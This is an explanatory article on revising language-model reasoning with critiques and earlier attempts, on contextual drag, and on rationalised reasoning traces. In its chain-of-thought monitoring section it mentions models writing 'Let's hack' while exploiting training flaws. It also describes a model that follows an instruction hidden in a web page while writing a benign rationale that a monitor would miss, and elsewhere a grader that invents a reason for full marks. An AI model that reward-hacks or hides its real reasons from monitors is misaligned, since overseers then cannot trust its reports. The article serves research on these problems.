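# Revising a model's reasoning with error feedback from its other attempts, and the risk of rationalised explanations

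## What reasoning traces, revision and rationalisation are

A large language model writes text one small piece at a time, and each piece depends on the user's question and what the model has written so far. Models solve harder problems when they write out intermediate steps before answering. Researchers call these written steps a chain of thought or a reasoning trace. Writing them out helps because a single pass through the network allows only a limited number of sequential operations, as Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring AI Reasoning*. A trace can be as long as the problem requires, and each step can use the ones before it.

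A model chooses each piece of text partly at random, so the same question can produce different traces and answers. A trace together with its answer is called an attempt (many papers call it a rollout), and a model's attempts at one problem form a group. The simplest way to use a group is a majority vote, which returns the most common answer and discards the traces. Revision also uses the traces. A person, a program or a model writes a critique of an attempt, explaining where and why it went wrong. The model then writes a new trace, called the revision, with the earlier attempts, the critiques or both in its prompt.

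A revision is often more coherent than the attempts it draws on, and more often correct. A model can produce a convincing revision by solving the problem again without the errors, or by starting from an answer it already has and writing an argument for it. The second process is rationalisation, and a reader may not be able to detect it from the finished text.

### A worked problem

In an invented example, a model is asked how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 4 or by 6. It makes three attempts, and a critic comments on the two wrong ones.

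| | Trace | Answer | Critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt 1 | There are 25 multiples of 4 and 16 multiples of 6. 25 + 16 = 41. | 41 | The sum counts some numbers twice. 12, for example, is on both lists. |
| Attempt 2 | There are 25 multiples of 4 and 16 multiples of 6, which makes 41. Numbers on both lists are multiples of 4 × 6 = 24, and there are 4 of those. 41 − 4 = 37. | 37 | Subtracting the overlap is right, but the overlap is larger than this. 12 is on both lists and is not a multiple of 24. |
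| Attempt 3 | There are 25 multiples of 4, 16 multiples of 6 and 8 multiples of 12. 25 + 16 − 8 = 33. | 33 | None needed |

A majority vote doesn't help here, since each answer has one vote. But the failed attempts contain most of a solution, because both have the two counts right and attempt 2 has the idea of subtracting the overlap. The method in *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses such partial solutions. It samples a group of attempts, puts the failed ones into a single prompt with a critique of each, and samples a new group of revisions. Here, the prompt would contain the question, attempts 1 and 2, and their critiques, but not attempt 3, so the number 33 would not appear in it.

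### Origins

The procedure dates back to two papers from March 2023. In *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), the same model drafts an output, comments on the draft and rewrites it, for up to four rounds. Rewriting raised scores by about 20 percentage points on average across seven tasks, but by 0.2 points at most in mathematics, because the model could not find its own mistakes. For 94% of the maths solutions, ChatGPT commented that everything looked good. When an outside source indicated which answers were wrong, the gain in mathematics rose above 5 points.

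*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) uses one component to act, another to score the result, and a third to turn a failure into a written lesson that stays in memory for the next try. An agent with this loop completed 130 of 134 household tasks in a text-based simulation.

Both methods work through one attempt after another. Later methods put several independent attempts at the same problem together in the prompt. In *Learning to Refine*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write a solution when given four of its own attempts. When all four were wrong, the model reached the correct answer only 5.9% of the time, but a vote among four wrong answers can never succeed. An old weakness of self-criticism also remains. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the field by Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), reports that self-correction gets worse when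 the critic shares the writer's blind spots.

### Four properties that come apart

Calling a trace "good" can mean that its answer is correct, or that the trace is coherent, valid or faithful. A coherent trace has steps that, read as text, fit together and lead to the answer. In a valid trace, each step is true or follows from earlier ones, so the trace supports its answer. A faithful trace reflects what actually led the model to its answer.

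In *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, Lee and Hockenmaier (2025) found that researchers use "faithfulness" in two senses. Some mean that the text is consistent with the question and with its own earlier steps. Others, including Nwadike and colleagues, mean that the text represents the model's internal process, which is the sense that matters for rationalisation.

A correct answer does not make a trace valid. A fourth attempt at the question above might find 24 multiples of 4, by leaving out 100, and 17 multiples of 6, by rounding up. The two errors cancel out, and 24 + 17 − 8 still gives the correct answer, 33. In a 2024 benchmark that Lee and Hockenmaier cite, invalid traces with correct answers reached 51.8% on a set of olympiad-level problems. Newer models may do better, and many such errors are harmless. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) sorts 24 traces that had a correct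 answer and an error somewhere. In 22 of them, the error was in an exploratory or repaired passage, a supplementary claim, or a calculation that did not affect the conclusion. Only two lacked a valid argument for their answer.

A correct answer also doesn't make a trace coherent. If the steps of a longer solution are shuffled, the final number stays the same but the text no longer leads to it. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) reports that one model grader given a shuffled solution solved the problem afresh, confirmed the answer and never examined the order of the steps. Another noticed that the order was reversed but made up a reason to award full marks.

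Reasoning can be valid without being coherent, and vice versa. If we deleted the step that counts the multiples of 12, "subtract 8" would still be valid because one could deduce it, but it would be incoherent because readers couldn't see where the 8 came from. Attempt 2 is coherent throughout, but its claim about multiples of 24 is false.

Attempt 2 may also be faithful. If the model did multiply 4 by 6 to find the overlap, its trace shows exactly where it went wrong, which helps with debugging. A faithful trace can therefore be invalid, and its answer can be wrong. In *FaithCoT-Bench*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had two experts label more than 1,000 traces from four models. Of the 790 correct answers, 185 came with an unfaithful trace, and of the 393 wrong answers, 189 came with a faithful one. The experts relied on signs in the text, such as skipped steps, because nobody can observe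 the internal process. They would have labelled an unfaithful trace with no such signs as faithful, so the figure of 185 may well be too low.

A trace can also be coherent without being faithful. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) altered a model's internal activity to push it towards "yes" as it answered a question about sport. The model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player and drew the conclusion that this premise supports. The argument is coherent, but the trace contains no mention of the intervention that caused the answer.

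That leaves the combination of validity with unfaithfulness, where every step is sound and the answer came from somewhere else.

### Rationalised traces

A rationalised trace is one that a model writes to justify an answer it has already chosen, but presents as the reasoning that led to that answer. A text that opens with "the answer is 33, and here is why" doesn't qualify, because it is openly a justification. The term was originally neutral. *STaR* (2022) has a model "rationalize" the correct answers to problems it got wrong, then trains the model on the results. Concern came later, with evidence that some explanations play no causal part in the decision. *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) accordingly distinguishes chain of thought as computation from chain of thought as rationalisation.

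*Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses separate notation for traces written with and without the answer in view. For a question Q, answer A and trace R, P(R | Q) is the probability distribution over the traces that a model writes from the question alone, and P(R | Q, A) is the distribution when the model also sees the answer. A trace is answer-visible if the prompt contains the correct answer or a correct solution, and answer-blind otherwise. When a model revises, the prompt also contains failed attempts and critiques, but the revised trace is still answer-blind unless the answer is there too. The answer can be present without being labelled as such, either because a critique reveals it or because one of the example attempts is correct.

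Now let the model revise its work on the divisibility question twice. One revision reads:

> There are 25 multiples of 4 and 16 multiples of 6. A number on both lists is a multiple of 12, the smallest number that 4 and 6 both divide. There are 8 of those, and adding 25 and 16 counts each of them twice. So the total is 25 + 16 − 8 = 33.

The other reads:

> Adding the 25 multiples of 4 to the 16 multiples of 6 gives 41, but this counts the multiples of 12 twice. There are 8 of them (12, 24, 36 and so on up to 96), and 41 − 8 = 33.

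Suppose the model wrote the first of these, the forward revision, from the question, attempts 1 and 2, and their critiques. It used the critic's remark about 12, worked out what the overlap had to be, and counted it. For the backward revision, the prompt also stated that the correct answer is 33. The model subtracted 33 from 41, which left 8 numbers to remove, then looked for something that occurs 8 times between 1 and 100 and found the multiples of 12. It then wrote the steps in the usual order and left out the search.

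Both revisions are coherent, reach the correct answer and contain only true steps, so either text could have been produced in either way. The backward revision never explains why the overlap consists of multiples of 12, but that doesn't show it was written backward, because Attempt 3 doesn't explain it either and a model that could see the answer could add the explanation in half a sentence.

The difference would show if the supplied answer were wrong. If the prompt gave 37, working backward would mean removing 4 numbers. There are 4 multiples of 24, so the result would be very like attempt 2. Tests of faithfulness rely on changes like this to get evidence from outside the text.

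Reasoning backwards from a given answer sometimes leaves visible signs in the text. *Many Paths to the Same Mistake* (2026) reports what happens when models write the reasoning of an imaginary student towards a given wrong answer. In one case the model correctly derived 18 and then arbitrarily changed the calculation to reach 36, and in another it correctly derived 10 and then subtracted something without justification to reach 4. Such unjustified steps are likely when the given answer is wrong, because no sound argument leads to it, whereas a model given a correct answer can use a sound argument for it.

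Judges that see only the text do not cleanly separate the cases. *TraceForge* (2026) trained a generator to write traces in the style of a particular model family, ending at an answer already given in the prompt. A judge model, GPT-6.1-SOL, estimated the probability that each trace came from that family, averaging 0.66 for genuine traces and 0.54 for generated ones. The gap is small, but the evidence is indirect because the judge was assessing authorship and was not told to look for signs that the answer had been given in advance.

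An answer-visible trace is not necessarily rationalised. A model may have the answer 33 in its prompt but still work through the problem and use the number only as a check. A model with no answer in its prompt can also settle on one before it starts writing. Cox and colleagues call this a pre-committed answer. They trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of five models just before the trace began. On most of their yes-or-no tasks, the classifiers predicted the final answer with a score above 0.9, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Prediction was weakest on logical deduction, where written steps helped the models most. The models had at most nine billion parameters and were well behind the current frontier, but the result shows that hiding the answer does not guarantee that the trace derives it.

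### What depends on the difference

A student model trained on reasoning traces is meant to learn steps it can repeat on new problems, where no answer is available. Peng and colleagues describe a mismatch between the training traces, which are generated from both the question and the answer, P(R | Q, A), and the student's task, which is to reason from the question alone, P(R | Q). They say the student picks up a confident "destination-aware" style that doesn't explore and fails when the answer is unknown.

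If a forward and a backward revision were identical word for word, a student would learn the same thing from either, so the harm comes from the collection as a whole. Over thousands of problems, a writer that has the answers will tend to leave out dead ends and choose steps for reasons that the question does not supply. When a student trained on such traces is asked how many numbers up to 100 are divisible by 6 or by 10, it has no total to work back from, so it needs the rule about common multiples that the backward method never used.

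Even a single well-written trace can mislead people who read traces to oversee a model. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue for automated monitors that read a model's trace and flag signs of misbehaviour. Models that exploit a flaw in their training have often written this in their traces, in phrases like "Let's hack". The researchers acknowledge that traces are incomplete, and expect monitoring to be most dependable on tasks so hard that the model has to write out its steps. A rationalised trace contains reasons that could support the action instead of the reasons that produced it. If a model recommends a supplier because of an instruction hidden in a web page, but writes a sensible paragraph about price and delivery times, a monitor that reads the paragraph will find nothing to flag.

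*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) treats this kind of omission, where the trace lacks the information needed to predict what the model will do, as the most acute monitoring failure. The problem is worse with recent frontier models because they can do more without written reasoning. Training directly for monitorability improved it in the paper's experiments, but it is still unknown how well the gains survive further training.

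## Choosing which other attempts the model sees

The designer of a revision method has to decide how many attempts to sample and how much of each to put in the prompt. Showing more attempts raises the chance that one of them contains a useful step, but it also adds errors and makes the prompt longer. Putting every trace into one prompt keeps the correct steps that a majority vote would discard, but *Consolidating Reasoning with Test-Time Training* (2026) points out that a model can use only so much of a long text. To deal with this, one published design shows a few short attempts once, another shows small random subsets over many rounds, and a third condenses the attempts into a summary.

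### Four attempts in one prompt

Generative Self-Refinement, the method of Wang and colleagues, is the simplest of the three. The model samples four attempts at a problem. A program keeps only the short write-up at the end of each attempt and discards the thinking before it. This saves a lot of space, because on hard contest problems an attempt averages more than 13,000 tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes) and the write-up averages fewer than 1,000. The next prompt contains the problem, the four write-ups, a warning that any or all of them may be wrong, and a request for a new solution. The model's response to this prompt is its final answer.

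A majority vote on the same four attempts costs almost nothing, so revision has to beat it to be worth doing. Wang and colleagues call the difference the refinement gap:

refinement gap = accuracy after revision − accuracy of a majority vote on the same attempts

They measured it for models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American mathematics contest for school students. Revision always beat a single attempt, but the smaller models gained little or nothing over the vote, and the gap tended to be larger from about 14 billion parameters up. The gap did not closely follow mathematical skill. A 7-billion-parameter reasoning model that solved 54.4% of the 2024 problems in one attempt had a gap of −0.8 points, while a 32-billion-parameter model that solved only 18.6% had a gap of 3.1. The size threshold is also rough, since in a separate test a 14-billion-parameter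 model did slightly worse by revising than by voting on the 2024 problems and equally well on the 2025 ones.

Prompting alone did not give small models this ability, so Wang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on solutions from a larger one. Half the examples were ordinary solutions and half were revisions of four attempts, including groups in which all four were wrong. Before training, revision and voting both averaged 39.4% across five mathematics benchmarks. After training, revision averaged 73.6% and voting 70.5%. Adding a fifth vote raised voting to 71.1%.

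The gap was widest on AIME 2024, at 6 points. Splitting those results by the number of correct attempts in the prompt shows where the gain came from. (The vote's figure for two correct attempts follows from its overall accuracy.)

| Correct attempts shown | Revisions | Right by majority vote | Right after revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 4 | 272 | 0 | 16 (5.9%) |
| 1 of 4 | 128 | 24 (18.8%) | 77 (60.2%) |
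| 2 of 4 | 144 | 136 (94.4%) | 129 (89.6%) |
| 3 of 4 | 156 | 156 (100%) | 152 (97.4%) |
| 4 of 4 | 260 | 260 (100%) | 260 (100%) |
| All | 960 | 576 (60.0%) | 634 (66.0%) |

Revision gained 53 correct answers in groups where one attempt was correct and 16 in groups where none was, but lost 11 in groups where two or three were. Most of the benefit therefore came from groups with a single correct attempt. A vote can pick that attempt only when the wrong answers all differ, and then only by luck.

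How the model used that correct attempt is less clear. *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?* (2026) points out that a model shown four candidates may select a correct one, combine steps from several flawed ones, or ignore them all and solve the problem again. Accuracy alone doesn't show which of these happened. A correct attempt in the prompt also creates a risk of rationalisation, because the model can see the answer before it revises. The 77 successes may therefore include both new derivations and rewordings of a correct attempt.

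In the 16 successes where the model saw no correct attempt, it cannot have selected the answer from the attempts. One of these problems gave the radii of two circles associated with a triangle and asked for the product of two sides. The four attempts answered 384, 26√39, 312 and 26. In its revision, the model tested and rejected the assumption that would produce 384, kept some values for an angle that also appeared in the second attempt, and found another route to the correct answer, 468. This looks like recombination, but a model can also succeed on its fifth try without reading the first four. If it solves a certain problem one time in ten, four attempts will all fail about 66% of the time, and a fifth will still succeed 10% of the time. *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?* therefore argues for comparing revisions with new attempts written without seeing the earlier ones. Wang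 and colleagues instead compared revision with methods that choose among the four attempts, which must score zero when all four are wrong, so the 5.9% doesn't show that reading failed attempts helped.

### Random subsets over several rounds

Four attempts are a small sample of what a model can produce. Recursive Self-Aggregation draws on more of them without lengthening the prompt. The method comes from Venkatraman, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Self-Aggregation Unlocks Deep Thinking in Large Language Models*, and it works as follows:

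1. The model samples a population of N attempts at the problem.
2. A program draws N random subsets of K attempts each from the population.
3. For each subset, the model reads the K attempts and writes one improved solution. The N new solutions replace the old population.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until there have been T rounds. The final answer comes from one member of the last population, picked at random.

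The standard setting is N = 16, K = 4 and T = 10, which produces 160 traces per problem. With a 4-billion-parameter model that had no special training for the task, this raised accuracy on AIME 2025 from 43.9% for a single attempt to 73.2%. A majority vote over 160 attempts reached 68.3%, and merging four attempts once reached 56.5%. On HMMT 2025, a harder contest, the method scored 47.6%, compared with 35.0% for the vote and 39.2% for repeatedly revising one solution. On SuperGPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate knowledge, the vote scored slightly higher than the method, at 48.2% to 47.4%. The method also raised the score of Gemini 3 Flash, which Google has since superseded, from 37.8% to 59.3% on the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-2.

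Venkatraman and colleagues tracked how often at least one member of the population was correct. On the mathematics tasks, this figure stayed fairly level while the population's average accuracy rose towards it, which suggests that these gains come mostly from spreading correct solutions found in the first round. On programming problems, the figure fell by 6 to 8%, so merging also lost some correct solutions.

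A rough calculation shows how a correct attempt spreads. Suppose one of 16 attempts is correct and each new prompt shows four attempts. On average, four of the 16 new prompts will include the correct one. If the model succeeds on 60% of those, as Wang and colleagues' trained model did with one correct attempt in four, the next population will contain about 2.4 correct solutions, and the number will keep growing. In general, a lone correct attempt tends to spread if the success rate on prompts that include it is above 1/K (25% here), where K is the number of attempts shown in each prompt, and to die out if the rate is lower.

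A larger population is more likely to contain a correct solution, but that solution needs more rounds to spread. Venkatraman and colleagues therefore recommend a smaller population if there is time for only a few rounds. Increasing the number of attempts per prompt from one to two brought the largest improvement, and going beyond three helped little on most tasks. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) uses a population of 12 attempts, three attempts per prompt and five rounds, because this setting used the least compute of those that performed close to the best. It produces 60 traces instead of 160.

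Merging can sometimes produce an answer better than any of the originals. *KARL* (2026) describes agents that search documents and answer open-ended questions. Voting doesn't directly apply to these questions because there are no fixed answers to count, so the model reads all the answers in one prompt and writes a combined one. When it was given five answers, the combined answer was better than every one of them 23.7% of the time on one benchmark. Returns diminished beyond 15 answers, which the paper attributes partly to the length of the prompt.

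### A bounded summary each round

*Rethinking Thinking Tokens* (Madaan, Didolkar and colleagues, 2025) proposes Parallel-Distill-Refine, which keeps the prompt short by summarising the model's drafts afresh in each round. (This is Lovish Madaan, not the Aman Madaan of *Self-Refine*.) The model first writes several drafts in parallel. It then condenses them into a summary with a fixed maximum length, which lists points of agreement, contradictions, intermediate results and open questions. In the next round, the model sees only the problem and the summary when it writes new drafts, and a new summary then replaces the old one. The last round produces a single solution.

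In the largest standard setting, the model writes 16 drafts, then 8, then 4, then the final solution. On AIME 2024, OpenAI's o3-mini scored 76.9% with one long trace, 81.5% when it revised a single solution repeatedly, and 86.7% with Parallel-Distill-Refine. All three methods had the same token limit along the path to the final answer, which doesn't count the tokens in discarded drafts.

The workspace can contain a few of the drafts themselves instead of a written summary, chosen either at random or by the model's own grades. Madaan and colleagues compared these options, using two drafts whenever drafts were carried forward, and found that the best choice depended on the model. On AIME 2025, with the largest thinking budget, o3-mini scored 83.5% with a summary, 77.9% with the two drafts it graded highest, and 72.1% with two random drafts. On AIME 2024, Gemini 2.5 Flash did best with its highest-graded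 drafts, scoring 90.6%, and the summary was barely better than random drafts.

A summary can also lose a correct solution among wrong ones. Madaan and colleagues looked at four problems that Gemini 2.5 Flash usually failed. When it wrote 32 first drafts per problem, three were correct for each of two problems and none were correct for the other two. Using more drafts and an extra round raised one of the first two problems from 7 correct runs in 16 to 10, but the other stayed at 3 in 16, even though it had just as many correct drafts. The two problems with no correct drafts had no correct runs, although one of them had a single correct run when the model used fewer drafts and rounds.

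They also used the known answers to control which drafts went into the workspace. Carrying forward only correct drafts improved accuracy, and carrying forward only wrong ones greatly reduced it in both models.

### How failed attempts pull the next one off course

Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, studied that drop directly, with 11 models and 8 tasks covering mathematics, science, code and puzzles. Each model solved the same problems with no draft in the prompt, with one wrong draft and with two. They told the models to check each draft step by step, give a verdict and then write a correct solution. The drafts came from the three open-weight models that did best on each task, so the mistakes were plausible.

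Accuracy typically fell by 10 to 20 points. These are the results for some of the models on 21 problems from HMMT 2025:

| Model | No draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.4% | 99.4% | 98.2% |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 84.8% | 85.7% |
| Nemotron-32B | 80.4% | 65.5% | 64.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61.0% | 48.5% | 49.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 58.6% | 20.5% | 24.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 49.7% | 36.9% | 41.4% |

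The strongest models lost the least, but the test was easy for them. Because of the cost, Cheng and colleagues ran GPT-5 and the Gemini models only on the mathematics sets, which they had chosen because the problems were hard for open-weight models. Gemini 3 Pro solved nearly all of them unaided. The results don't show how it would perform when shown plausible wrong drafts on problems it finds hard, or how newer frontier models would do.

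Cheng and colleagues used the Game of 24 to find out whether the drafts shape the new reasoning or merely distract from it. The player gets four numbers and must combine them with ordinary arithmetic to make 24, using each number once. Any solution can be drawn as a tree, with the numbers as leaves and the operations as branching points. The distance between two solutions is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and relabellings needed to turn one tree into the other.

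In an invented example, the task is to make 24 from 2, 3, 5 and 12, and a failed draft is (5 − 3) × 12 + 2, which makes 26. Changing the plus to a minus is a single relabelling and gives 22, which is still wrong. A correct solution, 12 ÷ (3 − 5 ÷ 2), is structured quite differently, so a model that stays close to the draft is unlikely to find it.

When the models saw a wrong draft, their answers were closer to that draft than the answers they gave with an empty prompt. The difference remained when Cheng and colleagues removed the sentence that allowed the model to reuse sound ideas. Accuracy on the game also fell. Qwen3-32B's accuracy dropped from 78.5% to 43.4% with one wrong draft and to 25.5% with two.

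Drag can build up when a model revises its own work repeatedly. GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy gradually declined over successive rounds, while a majority vote over independent attempts kept improving. The effect of a single draft may explain the decline. On the AIME 2024 problems, this model scored 51.9% with no draft, 17.5% when shown a wrong draft and 73.1% when shown a correct one. Showing it a draft therefore raises its accuracy only if the draft has a better than 62% chance of being correct. The model's own drafts are right 52% of the time, so one round of revision would lower its accuracy to about 46%, and another to about 43%. This estimate treats all the problems as equally hard and uses results with drafts from other models, so it explains the direction of the decline better than its size.

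### Labelling, filtering and retraining

Most models did worse with a wrong draft than with no draft, even when Cheng and colleagues told them repeatedly, in capital letters, that the draft was wrong and warned them not to copy its answer. The label recovered much of Nemotron-32B's loss on AIME 2024, where the model scored 83.8% with no draft, 67.5% with an unlabelled wrong draft and 76.9% with a labelled one. GPT-OSS-120B did worse with the label, scoring 43.8% with an unlabelled wrong draft and 25.0% with a labelled one. The main exception was MMLU-Redux, a general knowledge test, where several models did better with a labelled draft than with none.

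Models that noticed the error without being told did not reliably recover from it either. When GPT-OSS-20B correctly judged the draft to be wrong, it scored 33.9% on HMMT 2025, compared with 57.2% on the same problems with an empty prompt. The Nemotron models often did better in such cases than with an empty prompt. But selecting traces with a correct verdict favours each model's better runs, so this comparison overstates how well all the models do after noticing an error.

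Cheng and colleagues then tried cleaning up the draft before the model used it. In one version, the model rewrote the draft to correct it. In the other, it planned an approach without seeing the draft, then kept only the draft's steps that were correct and fitted the plan. This filtering was more reliable than rewriting. On a set of graduate science questions, GPT-OSS-20B scored 47.0% with an empty prompt, 26.7% with the raw draft, 33.3% with the rewritten draft and 43.7% with the filtered one. On HMMT 2025, filtering raised Nemotron-32B's score from 67.6% with the raw draft to 92.0%, above its 80.4% with an empty prompt. On a code-reasoning task, however, filtering recovered less than half of the accuracy that Qwen3-8B had lost with the raw draft. Both versions at least double the compute needed.

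For the other mitigation, Cheng and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-20B on 80,000 examples in which a trace checks a draft, then reuses it if it is correct or starts again as if the draft weren't there. When the model was shown a wrong draft, training raised its accuracy from 17.5% to 40.6% on AIME 2024, but only from 18.8% to 20.7% on AIME 2025. When it was shown a correct draft, its accuracy fell from 73.1% to 50.6% on AIME 2024 and from 73.6% to 49.0% on AIME 2025. If drafts are right about half the time, the gain and the loss roughly cancel out on the 2024 problems, and the trained model is worse by about 11 points on the 2025 problems.

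### Why revision can help and harm

Wang and colleagues compare a revision with a vote on the same attempts, whereas Cheng and colleagues compare it with a new attempt on an empty prompt. When every attempt is wrong, the vote scores zero, so any correct revision counts as a gain. But a new attempt might succeed more often than the revision, so the same 5.9% could be an improvement over the vote and still be evidence of drag when compared with a new attempt.

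The groups of attempts also differ. In 72% of the AIME 2024 revisions in the first table, at least one of the four attempts was correct, and Recursive Self-Aggregation works with mixed populations too. In their main test, Cheng and colleagues showed models only wrong drafts. When they mixed in correct ones, accuracy generally rose well above its level with an empty prompt, though some models still did poorly when most of the drafts were wrong.

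Training for revision explains part of the contrast. Wang and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model beat the vote only after training on groups of attempts. Venkatraman and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards only correct answers to the problem, made their model worse at merging on four of five tasks. Adding training prompts that contained four attempts made it better than the original on four of five. But the original model already gained a great deal from merging, so merging can help without this training.

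Model strength matters in both lines of work, but it is not the same as size. The refinement gap grows with parameter count, and the strongest closed models suffered the least drag. But within the open-weight families that Cheng and colleagues tested, larger models often did not suffer much less drag than smaller ones. Qwen3-32B lost nearly as much as Qwen3-8B on several tasks.

Finally, Cheng and colleagues kept only problems on which their draft-writing models had produced at least two correct and two wrong answers. On an ordinary mix of questions, the drops would probably be smaller than 10 to 20 points, because the model would get many of the questions right whatever the prompt contained. But the selected problems are the ones that matter for this procedure, since a problem that a model always solves needs no revision.

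### What to put in the prompt

When most of the attempts agree, a vote is probably enough, since revision slightly lowered accuracy in groups with two or three correct attempts. Revision is more useful when the answers are scattered. In that case, showing the model three or four finished solutions at once, without the thinking that preceded them, is sensible. Sampling them independently helps because, as *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) notes, the benefit depends on the diversity of the attempts. If there are many more attempts, showing random subsets lets all of them contribute. Models that summarise well can use a summary instead.

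Each round should also include at least one new attempt written without seeing any others. It may avoid a mistake that all the earlier attempts share, and comparing it with the other new attempts helps show whether seeing earlier ones is useful. *SPIRAL* (2026) proposes training the model to start afresh when no candidate looks promising. Earlier attempts are also worth keeping. In *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), some correct solutions became wrong as the model kept revising, and a vote over the whole chain recovered part of the lost accuracy.

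If a test or a known answer shows that an attempt is wrong, labelling it as wrong offers only weak protection. It is safer to leave the attempt out or to keep only the steps that pass a check against an independent plan.

Anyone who uses the revised traces as explanations or training material should also record whether the model saw a correct attempt. Accuracy is highest when it did, but a correct answer is then only weak evidence that the trace derived it. The method of Huang and colleagues avoids this problem by showing only failed attempts. That choice is also the most exposed to contextual drag, so the method succeeds only if the critiques help more than the errors harm.

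## Writing the error feedback, and what the critic knows

Error feedback can be as vague as "there is a mistake", which only prompts the revising model to try again, or as specific as "the answer is 33", which leaves it nothing to find. Most critiques fall in between. How much a critique helps depends on where it comes from and how closely it follows the attempt. Whether it encourages rationalisation depends largely on what information the critic was given, because a critic that has the correct answer can pass it on.

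### Four sources of criticism

The easiest critic to use is the model that wrote the attempt. *RealCritic* (2025) calls this self-critique, and calls criticism of another model's work cross-critique. A model critiquing its own attempt can catch arithmetic slips, but it still has the misconceptions it had when it wrote the attempt.

Some errors survive for a different reason. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, planted the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished response, and counted how often the model still reached the correct answer. The measure is:

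blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's text ÷ accuracy with the error in the user's text)

A model that recovers from 80% of the user's errors but only 28% of its own has a blind spot of 65%. The average across 14 open models without training in long reasoning was 64.5%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, so the models often had the knowledge they needed. Presenting errors as the user's helped less when they were errors the models had made and missed in their own work. When Tsui tested this, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) suggests having a model review its work in a new session, where the text no longer looks like its own. Tsui's figures for these errors suggest the gain would be modest.

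A stronger model can find errors that the writer lacks the knowledge to see, although two models with similar training may share some misconceptions. Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?*, tested how much an outside critic adds. They gave models up to ten attempts at each problem, with a program checking every answer and stopping at the first correct one. These are the average accuracies:

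| Task | Retry without feedback | Feedback from the same model | Feedback from the best outside model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omni-MATH (olympiad mathematics) | 43.9% | 48.6% | 60.5% |
| Codeforces (programming) | 52.8% | 57.0% | 68.7% |
| BBEH Linguini (language puzzles) | 12.0% | 12.6% | 21.6% |
| ARC-AGI-1 (grid puzzles) | 18.2% | 26.9% | 33.2% |

Much of the apparent benefit of self-criticism came from trying again. On Omni-MATH, retrying alone raised accuracy by 20.7 points, and adding the model's own feedback raised it only another 4.7. The last column's figures are somewhat optimistic because they use whichever critic turned out best for each model. Gains also varied far more with the model receiving the feedback than with the critic.

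The results of tests and tools don't depend on the reviser's beliefs, so a unit test can fail a program that the model judged correct. In their method GOLF, Huang and colleagues use runtime errors and failed tests as feedback on code. For tasks with explicit instructions, a program writes a sentence reporting the result of each check, such as how many different words a response contains and how many it needs. Feedback like this is precise about the result but usually not about the reasoning that led to it. A test also catches only what its author thought to check, and if the model writes the tests, they can contain the same misreading of the task as its solution. In mathematics, a program can compare final answers, but it can't find the faulty step in an ordinary written argument.

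The fourth source is a comparison of successful and failed attempts. In *TextualRL*, Huai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) have a model look for the earliest visible difference between the two. In the worked problem, attempts 2 and 3 first differ where one counts multiples of 24 and the other counts multiples of 12, which is where the mistake is. But a difference isn't always a cause, since a successful attempt may simply have taken another route. This comparison is also impossible when every attempt fails, which is when help is most needed. In that case, Huai and colleagues look for a failure common to at least two tasks and treat any repair as a hypothesis. They use the results to edit an agent's general instructions, not individual traces. Using such comparisons to critique single traces would give the critic access to a correct solution.

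### What GOLF's preliminary study measured

Before training anything, Huang and colleagues compared four kinds of feedback on 500 mathematics problems that Qwen3-8B had failed in all four attempts. They sampled four revisions per problem with each kind of feedback, giving 2,000 revisions for each kind.

They report pass@4, the share of the 500 problems with at least one correct revision among the four, and accuracy, the share of all 2,000 revisions that are correct. A problem with one correct revision counts fully towards pass@4 but counts as only one success out of four towards accuracy. The last two columns below give the percentages as counts.

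| Feedback | Pass@4 | Accuracy | Problems solved | Correct revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only that the solution is wrong | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0 | 0 |
| Other failed attempts | 18.80% | 6.65% | 94 | 133 |
| An external critique | 27.60% | 17.00% | 138 | 340 |
| Both | 30.40% | 17.55% | 152 | 351 |

Other failed attempts helped the model reach some new solutions, but not reliably. Problems solved this way had an average of 1.4 correct revisions, compared with 2.5 when the model had a critique. This fits Huang and colleagues' explanation that other attempts widen the search without showing which of the ideas in them are right.

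The case for combining the two sources is weaker. Adding the other attempts to the critique solved 14 more problems and produced 11 more correct revisions, but these gains could be due to chance. The number of correct revisions per solved problem fell slightly, to 2.3, although Huang and colleagues interpret the higher accuracy as a sign of more consistent solutions.

The zero in the first row is also an uncertain baseline. The model saw its failed solution in that condition, so contextual drag may have held it back, and the study has no comparison with new attempts made without that solution in the prompt.

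The critic was a model with 235 billion parameters, about 30 times as many as the reviser. Huang and colleagues don't say whether it had the correct answers. The critic was supposed to suggest revisions as well as find errors, so some of the successes may owe more to its mathematical ability than to the reviser's.

### Comments tied to the solver's own steps

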